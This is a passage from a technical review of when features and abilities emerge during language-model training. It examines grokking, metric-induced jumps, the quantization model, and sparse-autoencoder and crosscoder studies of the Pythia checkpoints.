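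Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for it earlier in training. They computed the loss with only the five key frequencies kept, to measure how well the general rotation method would do alone, and again with those five removed, to measure how well the network does without it. Both measures changed continuously before test accuracy jumped. The researchers divided training into three phases. The network first memorises its examples, then builds the rotation method while the memorised answers remain, and finally loses the memorised answers through weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking weights towards zero. Test accuracy jumps in this last phase, after the rotation method has formed.

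Two gradual processes can produce a sudden jump in accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that on some test question, memorisation gives a wrong answer a score of 10, while the rotation method's score for the correct answer rises steadily from 0 to 8. The network answers incorrectly throughout this rise. If weight decay then steadily lowers the wrong answer's score from 10 to 6, the network answers correctly as soon as that score drops below 8.

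A continuous measure of performance would not have exposed the build-up. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out, test loss is continuous, and it too changed sharply after the components were in place. The measures that did expose the build-up required a full understanding of the finished network, which nobody has for a large language model. The training conditions were also special. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar form of regularisation, and this kind of competition between memorised and general solutions depends on repeated training on a small dataset, whereas the language models in the induction-head experiments never saw the same text twice.

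The network's frequencies are separate enough to count, but this is partly due to the task. A pattern on 113 numbers can have only 56 different frequencies, apart from a constant, so any solution of this type uses a whole number of them. Each frequency corresponds to a circle on which the numbers lie in order, much like the circle of weekdays. The count also depends on the criterion, since six frequencies had appreciable strength where numbers enter the network, but later layers made significant use of only five.

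### A small model trained on Shakespeare

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a sudden change in ordinary text prediction. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, in five runs of 600 epochs. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Only some of their measures changed suddenly.

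| Measure | Course during training |
|---|---|
| Training and validation loss | Smooth |
| Average length of correct words | S-shaped rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters |
| Number of different incorrect words | Peak near epoch 250, then a collapse |
| Number of different correct words | Growth in several phases, with a sharp acceleration between epochs 250 and 400 |
| Variance of correct-word counts, divided by their mean | Brief return towards 1 at epochs 230–250, then settles below 1 |
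| Distance of correct-word counts from a Poisson distribution | Sharp rise at epochs 230–250 |

The last two measures come from splitting the generated text into 21-word windows and counting the correct words in each. Rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Hong and Hong regard the agreement between their measures as evidence of a real internal reorganisation.

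This argument requires the measures to be more independent than they are. Suppose each of the 21 words is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The ratio of variance to mean is then 1 − p for the number of correct words and p for the number of incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Any such rise in the share of correct words, fast or slow, would produce this kind of swap, which Hong and Hong report as a sign of reorganisation. The brief return towards 1 needs another explanation.

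Their method of generating text could also make a gradual change look sharper. By default, they chose the most probable character at every position. If the probability of the right character rises from 0.49 to 0.51 against a single rival, this method goes from never choosing it to always choosing it. Their dating is also loose, because they match the sharp changes at epochs 230–250 with a shift in word frequencies shown at epoch 350. They measured only the generated text, and they acknowledge that the link to changes inside the network remains an open question. The study shows that the kind of text a model produces can change quickly while its loss declines smoothly, but it does not identify a unit that formed.

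### How a metric creates a jump

Accuracy on whole words or whole answers is a strict metric, because one wrong character or token means the word or answer counts as wrong. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average loss per token | Expected correct tokens out of ten | Accuracy on whole answers |
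|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, whole-answer accuracy rises only from near zero to about a tenth. From 0.9 to 0.99 per token, it climbs from about a third to nine tenths. The curve is steeper for longer answers and shallower when errors tend to occur together. If the ten tokens were always all right or all wrong, the two accuracies would be equal.

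The dispute over such jumps has mostly concerned model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This definition compares different models, so it leaves open whether any one of them acquired the ability suddenly during training. A jump in performance with model size is not evidence of a jump during training, or vice versa.

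Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produces these jumps. On their account, the same model outputs give an abrupt curve under a nonlinear or all-or-nothing metric and a smooth, predictable one under a linear or continuous metric. In their addition example, according to Quanta Magazine, the ability to add had seemed to appear all at once, but a score for how much of the digit sequence was correct improved gradually with model size.

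All-or-nothing scores are still useful, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues objected to the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, not to the metrics themselves. Their argument implies that a jump in exact-match accuracy is not enough to show that the model changed suddenly. But it doesn't show that the model changed gradually, because a continuous score averaged over many questions can hide abrupt changes on individual ones.

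### Jumps that remain under a continuous measure

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested the argument on checkpoints saved during training. It scored each checkpoint on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct option, and by the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct ones, so giving four options equal probability gives a score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and a perfect answer gives a score of 0. All three measures began to improve only when the model's training loss had fallen below a certain value.

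This is good evidence that pass-or-fail scoring is not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence of sudden onset in time, because Du and colleagues plotted performance against training loss instead of training steps. Late in a run, loss can take many steps to fall by a small amount, so a sharp bend on their plots may correspond to a long stretch of training. A bend where performance starts to rise is also less abrupt than a jump from one level to another.

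Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) reply differently in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of seeds and varied the width and depth of the network. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that did poorly, with few runs in between.

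When runs split into successes and failures like this, a gradual change can look abrupt. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score 5 per cent, and five increasingly large models succeed with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average score then rises evenly from 13.5 to 81.5 per cent. But a researcher who trains one model of each size will get a score of either 5 or 90 per cent each time, and will probably see a jump somewhere in the middle. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, the most common score jumped at a particular model size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

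When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, the runs still formed two groups, so the scoring did not create them. There was also one real threshold, a minimum size well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums at any width, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers.

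Training large models from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the readout of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, with random weights. They then trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero on MMLU. With 10 per cent, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 per cent, nearly all runs scored at least 25 per cent. The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). A model three times the size succeeded with every seed on the same mixture.

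The two groups here differed mostly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, though the runs above 25 per cent had also recovered some knowledge. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each model either firmly has a given skill or lacks it. Their experiments support this for the few skills they tested in networks that had finished training, but do not show how long a successful run took to acquire the skill.

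Averaging training curves across seeds can make sudden changes look gradual. If fifty runs each jump within 100 steps, but at times scattered between steps 5,000 and 10,000, their average rises smoothly over those 5,000 steps. The jumps are visible only when each run is plotted separately.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Averaging over skills hides jumps in the same way, and in 2023 Michaud and colleagues built a theory on this, the quantization model. It assumes that what a network can learn comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. It also assumes that networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first and that the frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a power law.

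If the frequency of the k-th quantum is proportional to 1/k², and learning it removes all the avoidable loss on the tokens that depend on it, then the first quantum removes 61 per cent of the avoidable loss. After ten quanta 5.8 per cent remains, and after a hundred 0.6 per cent. The 101st removes only 0.006 per cent of the original amount, too little to show on a plot. In general, frequencies proportional to 1/k^(1+α) leave a loss roughly proportional to n^(−α) after n quanta, which is a smooth power law like those that describe the loss of real language models. The same calculation applies to model size, if larger networks can hold more quanta, and to training time, if longer training lets them learn rarer ones.

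Michaud and colleagues illustrated the theory with small networks that had to learn many separate puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether a particular handful of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on a single puzzle dropped abruptly, while the average over all of them declined smoothly. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), places this setting among the solvable models of emergence. Michaud and colleagues designed the puzzles to be separate, like the features in the toy model of superposition, so the experiment shows that the theory is consistent but not that language divides into quanta. A smooth power law does not prove that language does, since skills that each improve gradually could add up to the same curve.

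The loss on individual tokens gives a more direct view. Olsson and colleagues measured it on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* while induction heads were forming. The loss fell dramatically on the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times, but rose on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Such changes partly cancel in the average over all tokens. Induction heads affect so much text that they still left a bump in the total loss curve, but Olsson and colleagues expected the emergence of arithmetic, for example, to be microscopic there.

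### What a claim of sudden onset has to show

A convincing case for a sudden change needs a continuous measure, closely spaced checkpoints, and a set of inputs narrow enough that other skills do not hide the change. It also needs several seeds, plotted separately, to show whether the change is typical and whether its timing varies.

These tests don't identify what formed, and grokking passes all of them when they are applied to test loss, even though the mechanism behind it grew gradually. Researchers therefore also need to find the internal change, measure its growth separately from the model's performance, and intervene on it to confirm that the performance depends on it. Induction heads in small models come closest to meeting this full standard for a sudden change, though with only one run per model. There is much less internal evidence for abilities that appear with model size. Berti,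 Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence and ask for a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability. Most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against that criterion.

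## Features traced through the checkpoints of language models

Since 2024, several groups have tracked features directly in language models by applying SAEs or crosscoders to successive checkpoints from the same training run. Most of this work uses Pythia, so its estimates of when features appear depend on how the developers trained those models and which checkpoints they saved.

### The Pythia runs

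Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each training step uses 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. They saved the weights before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step.

| Step | Tokens so far | Share of the run | Next checkpoint |
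|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.27 billion | 0.09% | 256 |
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.36% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.70% | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7.0% | 11,000 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% | none |

"Early in training" can therefore mean different things depending on whether one counts steps, tokens or checkpoints. Step 1,000 falls within the first hundredth of the run, but by then the model has processed 2.1 billion tokens, and eleven checkpoints come before it.

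Some changes come much later. Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, 45 per cent of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms were more common in the training text. Smaller models mostly never showed this correlation.

### Thirty-two checkpoints in one dictionary

Ge and colleagues' crosscoder study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives the most detailed record of individual features. They took activations from the middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints each. Their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M had 98,304 latents, and the one for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768.

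Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed at step 0, when the weights were still random. Their decoder norm, the length of the decoder vector, dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then declined slowly for the rest of training. The norms of the others stayed near zero until about step 1,000, then grew and peaked at widely different times. A few latents appeared only late in training.

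An untrained transformer can already have features because it starts from a separate vector for each token, and its layers, even with random weights, produce similar activations when the token is the same. An SAE can therefore pick out individual tokens before the model has learned anything. Consistent with this, most latents in the two lowest layers of Pythia-160M, which mostly deal with single tokens, existed from the start of training.

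Ge and colleagues also measured how long each later latent took to grow from its first appearance to its peak. The times varied considerably, so some latents formed abruptly and others gradually. But this measure can make a sudden onset look slow. A latent that reaches 90 per cent of its final strength within 1,000 steps and then rises slowly until step 100,000 counts as taking nearly 100,000 steps.

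Most of these latents lasted once they had formed. Their decoder norms were above a cutoff of 0.3 at more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints, or at least 20. Only 21 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a latent that was absent up to step 512 could reach that total only if its norm passed the cutoff by about step 2,000 and stayed above it almost to the end. Many latents therefore probably did much of their growing between steps 512 and 2,000.

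Ge and colleagues also compared the direction of each latent's decoder vector across checkpoints. The directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. After that the vectors rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after the sharp turn. The slow rotation is informative, but the sharp turn may add little to the evidence from the decoder norms. A latent that has not yet formed has a tiny decoder vector, whose direction may be close to arbitrary, and two arbitrary directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is typically about 0.04.

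More complex latents tended to peak later. The researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen latents from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (a rich theme across varied contexts). The ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

Types of latent that simple rules can identify arose in a clearer order. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Latents that fire when a pair of tokens recurs, and latents specific to certain contexts, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the fact that induction heads depend on a previous-token head.

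To connect latents with behaviour, Ge and colleagues looked at sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with a noun further back. In Pythia-160M, latents for plural nouns appeared first, and latents that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" appeared later. The latents that contributed most to the right answer changed during training. Removing a few tens of the most important latents disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only those largely preserved it, whereas randomly chosen latents had far less effect. On a harder task, working out which of two people receives an object, removing the top latents also hurt performance, but the top latents alone were not enough to restore it.

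### How far decoder norms can be trusted

All these dates depend on treating a latent's decoder norm as the strength of a feature. To check this, Ge and colleagues took a crosscoder with 6,144 latents and trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict from the activation alone whether a latent fires. If the feature is present in the activation, the probe should make few errors. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across latents.

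This correlation is good evidence that the decoder norm tracks whether a feature is present, but much weaker evidence about how suddenly the feature formed, because curves of very different shapes can correlate this strongly. Suppose a probe's error falls by the same amount at each of 32 checkpoints, while the decoder norm is zero at the first 16 and jumps to one for the last 16. The correlation between them is −0.866.

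The norm reflects a feature's share of the activation, because the researchers rescaled the activations from every checkpoint to the same average length. In a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford, this scaling made the latents present at initialisation seem to peak well after the start of training. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position, and at first these vectors account for most of the activation's length, leaving the token latents with a small share.

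A latent can appear suddenly even when the concept behind it does not. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three latents that all fire on long passages of repeated text. Each existed during a separate stretch of training and appeared and disappeared abruptly. The researchers then searched crosscoders of several sizes for latents whose decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. At every checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one such latent was active, and larger dictionaries divided the same period among more latents. The concept was present throughout, but the crosscoder represented it with different latents at different stages of training.

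Such splitting was rare and mostly affected latents that fire often. Ge and colleagues think that the inputs the model responds to may shift slightly during training, enough to make separate latents worthwhile. Splitting could also partly explain why latents that respond to recurring pairs appear late. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which would be steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. Some latents first seen at step 10,000 or later could have replaced earlier ones.

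### What models learn before step 1,000

The loss falls quickly in the first 1,000 steps, when few of the later latents exist. Ge and colleagues suggest that models spend this period learning simple word statistics. They compared the predictions of both Pythia models with the frequencies of single tokens and two-token sequences in a sample of 10 million tokens. Predictions moved close to both sets of frequencies early in training, as the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using only these frequencies. The researchers therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

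Ge and colleagues looked for a matching change in geometry with the dimensionality formula from the toy model of superposition, which gives the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself. The sum of these fractions shows how widely the features spread through the space. It is 2 for two perpendicular vectors and 1 for two that point the same way. In both Pythia models the sum fell and then rose around the turning point, and in Pythia-160M it ended at about 70 per cent of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the initial features being squeezed together to make room for new ones.

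That reading goes somewhat beyond the measurement. Researchers know the true features in the toy model, but here the sum is over latents, so it depends on how many the crosscoder has. The total was lower for Pythia-6.9B, which the researchers attribute to its smaller dictionary of latents. Many latents are also growing or fading around step 1,000, and a weak latent that overlaps with strong ones gets a very small fraction. The dip could therefore partly reflect changes in the vectors' lengths, not only in how tightly they are packed.

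Other measurements show that models learn more than raw frequencies in this period. He and colleagues trained probes on the readout, which has one row of weights for each token, to tell whether a word belongs to a given category, such as animals, in the lexical database WordNet. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy over 35 categories rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.87 at the end of training. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. From step 512 onwards, the median accuracy exceeded that of a probe that used only surface properties such as word length and frequency.

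The activations also contain grammatical information early in training. In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe on the final layer classified the subject of a simple phrase as singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Probes that He and colleagues ran on the prompt's tokens alone stayed near chance, so the tokens alone don't explain the result.

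These findings are compatible with a statistical phase, since words in the same category tend to have similar neighbours, and training a model to predict which word follows which can lead it to group them. But they are evidence against the idea that there is no structure before step 1,000. A probe can detect structure well before a crosscoder does, because a probe needs only one direction that separates two labels, while a crosscoder latent has to be sparse and reduce the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty.

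### Gradual formation when each SAE starts from the last

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, followed features without a shared dictionary. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one. In an example on Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one needed 5 to 15 million. Each latent keeps its index from one SAE to the next, so the researchers could track what it responded to through training.

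Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which fire on one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which fire on several related tokens. A feature for user authentication, for example, might fire on both "authentication" and "getRole()". Token-level features were present from step 0. Many other latents fired on unrelated inputs at first and only later came to represent a token or a concept. The intermediate examples in which concepts are still forming come from steps 5,000 to 11,000.

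To measure how far a feature had formed, they took the 25 inputs that activated its latent most strongly at the final checkpoint. At each earlier checkpoint they calculated

progress = average similarity among the 25 activations − average similarity among random activations,

using cosine similarity between every pair. For most features the curve rose smoothly, and the researchers concluded that features mostly form gradually. Token-level features scored high from the start, and concept-level features started low, rose and then levelled off.

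Where a curve starts depends largely on the inputs. Xu and colleagues mention features that fire on two forms of a word. Such a feature might have ten inputs ending in "-ing" and fifteen in "-ed". Of the 300 possible pairs of inputs, 45 + 105 = 150 contain the same form twice. If activations for the same form are alike even in an untrained network, the feature starts halfway up the scale before any learning. This fits the intermediate curves that the researchers saw for such features.

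The progress measure can also rise smoothly when the activations for single inputs change suddenly. Suppose the 25 inputs contain 25 different tokens, and each activation jumps from an unrelated position into a common cluster, one input at a time. After 5 inputs have jumped, 3 per cent of the pairs are alike. After 13, 26 per cent are alike, and after 20, 63 per cent. The method does avoid the blurring from averaging over many features, because each feature has its own curve.

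Choosing the inputs at the final checkpoint also biases the measure. It guarantees that the inputs belong together at the end, and it leaves out inputs that a feature responded to only earlier. One latent fired at step 0 on the word "firm" in every sense, including "a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, it fired only when "firm" meant a company. The 25 final inputs would all be about companies, so the measure would not show this narrowing.

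Xu and colleagues tested whether their early SAEs might use up latents on early features and leave too few for later ones. They started from the final SAE and worked backwards through the checkpoints, and the progress curves looked much the same. They also found that a latent's decoder vector kept changing direction after the latent's meaning had become stable, and settled only late in training. This agrees with the slow rotation found in the crosscoder study.

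They also offer a mathematical reason to expect gradual change. If gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small enough, one training step changes an activation by less than a small ε. But most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the changes between them can add up to nearly 1,000ε. The bound therefore does not rule out a feature forming between two neighbouring checkpoints.

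### Emergence as causal importance

A feature may exist before the model uses it for a particular task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) call a feature emergent when it becomes important for an answer. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, using Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about one billion parameters. The task was again subject-verb agreement.

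For each latent, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if they set the latent to zero. They divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the sizes at all checkpoints. If the effects at three checkpoints are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the latent's scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The scores show when a latent mattered most, but not whether it helped or hindered, because the calculation drops the sign. A latent that weakens the preference for the correct verb at one checkpoint and strengthens it by the same amount at another gets the same score at both.

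In Pythia-1B, accuracy on agreement rose from about 50 per cent after 128 million tokens of training (step 64) to over 90 per cent after 4 billion (step 2,000). Many latents that were important at 4 billion tokens were still important at the end of training. Others were important at only one of those points, although accuracy hardly changed between them. Early on, the model relied on latents for fragments such as "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens it used one for plural nouns that denote people, such as "students" and "bloggers". A latent for prepositions became important only later.

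This is evidence that the features behind a skill keep changing after the skill has levelled off, but it does not show that they form suddenly, because Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints around which accuracy or activations changed sharply, and with only three checkpoints a steady rise looks the same as a jump.

### Concepts read with the final dictionary

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found that features appeared much later in training. They gave Pythia-12B about 26,000 multiple-choice exam questions and trained an SAE with 512 latents on the activations from the end of training. They kept latents with reliable labels, such as "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Warranty Types in Law". Then they ran the same SAE on activations from 25 checkpoints and counted how many of these concepts became active.

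During the first 1,000 steps, fewer than 3 per cent of the concepts were active. The share rose 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell 32 points by step 30,000, rose 56 by step 40,000, and exceeded 99 per cent by the end. Physics and mathematics showed some activity from the first steps, while history and biology showed none until about step 10,000.

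The large dip is hard to explain as lost knowledge. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its features, or that training was temporarily less effective. The first explanation is plausible because an SAE from the final checkpoint detects a concept only if the activation already points in roughly its final direction. Both studies that followed directions found that they keep rotating, so this SAE would miss a concept that was present at step 30,000 but lay along a different direction.

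The SAE also keeps only the strongest latent for each question. If all activations shared one large component early in training, perhaps because every prompt has the same format, most questions would activate the same few latents, even if smaller components already separated physics from law. As the shared component shrank, many concepts would seem to appear at once.

### Why the dates disagree

Although all four studies examined Pythia, they used different model sizes and measured different events.

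| Study | Pythia models | Sign that a feature has emerged | Period of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 160M, 6.9B | Its decoder norm rises in a shared dictionary | Mostly from about step 1,000, with varied peaks |
| Xu and colleagues | 160M, 410M, 1.4B | Its final top inputs have similar activations | Gradual, with token-level features present at step 0 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | 1B | Removing it changes the choice of verb | Between steps 64 and 2,000, and again later |
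| Sawmya and colleagues | 12B | It activates a latent from the final SAE | Large jumps between steps 10,000 and 40,000 |

A single feature could produce all of these results. Suppose a model begins to represent legal text at step 1,000, first in contracts and later in court reports and news. It starts using this feature to answer questions at step 5,000, and the feature's direction keeps rotating until step 35,000. A crosscoder would date the feature's onset to step 1,000. The similarity measure would rise gradually as more kinds of legal text joined the cluster. A test of causal importance would date the onset to step 5,000, and an SAE trained on the final checkpoint might not detect the feature in checkpoints before about step 35,000.

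The choice of checkpoints also matters, even with a shared dictionary. A crosscoder's loss adds up the reconstruction errors from every checkpoint. In the study by Ge and colleagues, 21 of 32 checkpoints came from step 1,000 or later. A latent that lasts from step 1,000 to the end can reduce the error at all 21, whereas one that exists only between steps 16 and 512 can reduce it at most six. With a limited number of latents, the crosscoder will tend to represent lasting features better than short-lived early ones.

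He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights of Pythia-1B at 32 checkpoints, and 24 per cent of its latents peaked early and then declined. When they fitted one only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02 per cent. How common these early features appear can therefore depend on whether the researcher includes the first few hundred steps.

### Checkpoint spacing and learning-rate warm-up

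Pythia's checkpoint spacing changes at step 1,000, which is the only checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000. Features that start to form at steps 550, 750 and 950 would all show their first growth at that checkpoint. A cluster of onsets at step 1,000 could therefore come from features that started forming at different times over a period in which the model processes about 3 billion tokens.

The spacing of the checkpoints can make a feature that grows steadily seem to start late. Suppose a feature grows at a constant rate from step 0 and reaches full strength at step 10,000. It has 1 per cent of its final strength at step 128, 5 per cent at step 512, 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 20 per cent at step 2,000. If a plot spaces the checkpoints evenly, the curve is almost flat for the first eleven and then climbs in a straight line, so the feature seems to begin at about step 1,000. A logarithmic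 time axis has a similar effect.

Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis with every second checkpoint and obtained nearly the same curves. This does not rule out an effect of checkpoint spacing, because the remaining checkpoints are still spaced exponentially early in training and evenly later.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, also changes around this time. It starts low and rises to its maximum during a warm-up period, which in Pythia ends at step 1,430, or 1 per cent of the run, according to He and colleagues. If the rate rises in a straight line, the first 512 steps together move the weights about as far as 92 steps at the full rate. The first 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 350 full-rate steps, and the first 2,000 to about 1,285. Between steps 512 and 2,000, the step count roughly quadruples while the full-rate equivalent grows fourteenfold. A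 feature whose growth kept pace with the learning rate would therefore speed up sharply around step 1,000.

In Pythia, the readout changes mainly between steps 512 and about 1,600, a period that includes the end of warm-up. He and colleagues tested the effect of warm-up on the readout by training one 31-million-parameter model with the usual warm-up of 1,430 steps and another with 715. The median latent peaked at the same step in both. In other runs they changed only the readout's learning rate. Each fourfold increase moved the median peak one checkpoint earlier, from step 128 to 64 and then to 32.

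The second result makes the first less conclusive. During a linear warm-up, the learning rate summed over steps grows with the square of the step number, so quadrupling the rate halves the number of steps needed to reach the same sum, which matches the observed shift. Halving the warm-up only doubles the rate at each early step, which would move a peak from step 64 to about step 45. That shift could easily go unnoticed with checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. The experiment also had only one run per condition, and it examined the readout rather than the middle layers where the crosscoder studies found their turning point.

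Many lasting features in Pythia become measurable between steps 512 and 2,000, but the existing evidence does not clearly support a more precise time. We don't yet know whether each feature forms suddenly in that range, or whether the features would form at the same point in training under another learning-rate schedule.

### Other runs and model families

Ge and colleagues found the same two types of latent and the same turning point in two more Pythia-160M models trained from different random seeds, and again with a crosscoder trained on a different collection of text. The result therefore does not depend on one set of starting weights or on the text used for the analysis. But these models share Pythia's training schedule and checkpoint spacing.

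The Stanford GPT-2 run is a better test of whether checkpoint spacing explains when latents begin to rise. Its latents also began to rise around step 1,000, which is 0.25 per cent of its 400,000 steps. Xu and colleagues list a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 2,000, so there are 29 between steps 512 and 2,000, where Pythia has one. This is evidence against spacing being the whole explanation, unless the 32 checkpoints used for the crosscoder were spaced like Pythia's.

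Xu and colleagues applied SAE-Track to Stanford's small and medium GPT-2 models and again found that features formed mostly gradually. The small model showed one abrupt change, which was caused by the way progress was measured. Very early in training, nearly all of its activations pointed the same way, so random pairs had a similarity close to 1. The progress measure subtracts this similarity, so it fell to almost zero for every feature and then recovered.

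Evidence from other model families is more limited. Ge and colleagues could not extend their analysis to BLOOM or OLMo because neither has early enough checkpoints. In the larger model OLMo-2-7B, He and colleagues found that the readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1 to 3 per cent of the main training phase. This is a similar fraction to Pythia's, but the OLMo peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12), unlike Pythia's.

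The point at which models learn subject-verb agreement varies less across model families when measured in tokens than as a fraction of training. Bayazit and colleagues saw accuracy pass 90 per cent by about 4 billion tokens in Pythia-1B. In OLMo-1B it improved markedly at around 2 billion tokens, with further changes at 4 and 33 billion, and in BLOOM-1B it jumped at 6 billion. Four billion tokens is 1.4 per cent of Pythia's training but 0.13 per cent of OLMo's, which covers 3 trillion.

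## Tests on random networks and random dictionaries

The crosscoder studies found latents that already existed at step 0, when a network's weights were still random. SAEs can therefore yield units even from an untrained network. To test how closely such units resemble those that training produces, some researchers apply ordinary SAEs to networks with random weights. Others fix part of the SAE at random values and apply it to a trained network.

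### What a threshold does to continuous data

Suppose a quantity inside a network follows a Gaussian distribution, and a latent outputs that quantity but sets everything below two standard deviations above the mean to zero. The latent is then active on 2.3 per cent of inputs, or 0.13 per cent if the cutoff is three standard deviations. It looks like a detector for some rare property, even though the quantity varies continuously, with no gap at the cutoff.

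Researchers usually inspect a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, which makes the illusion stronger. Out of a million Gaussian values, the top 25 all lie above about four standard deviations, so someone who reads only those 25 texts will not see the roughly 6,000 inputs that fell between 1.9 and 2 standard deviations and came out as zero.

The values before the threshold are more informative. If a property is either present or absent, they should form two clusters, and moving the cutoff within the gap between them should not change which inputs are active. In the Gaussian case, raising the cutoff from 2 to 2.1 makes about a fifth of the active inputs inactive.

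### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and kept 32 active per token. The researchers compared the trained models with three random versions and a noise control. The random versions differ in their layer weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

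| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | Pythia's original starting weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
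| Noise control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

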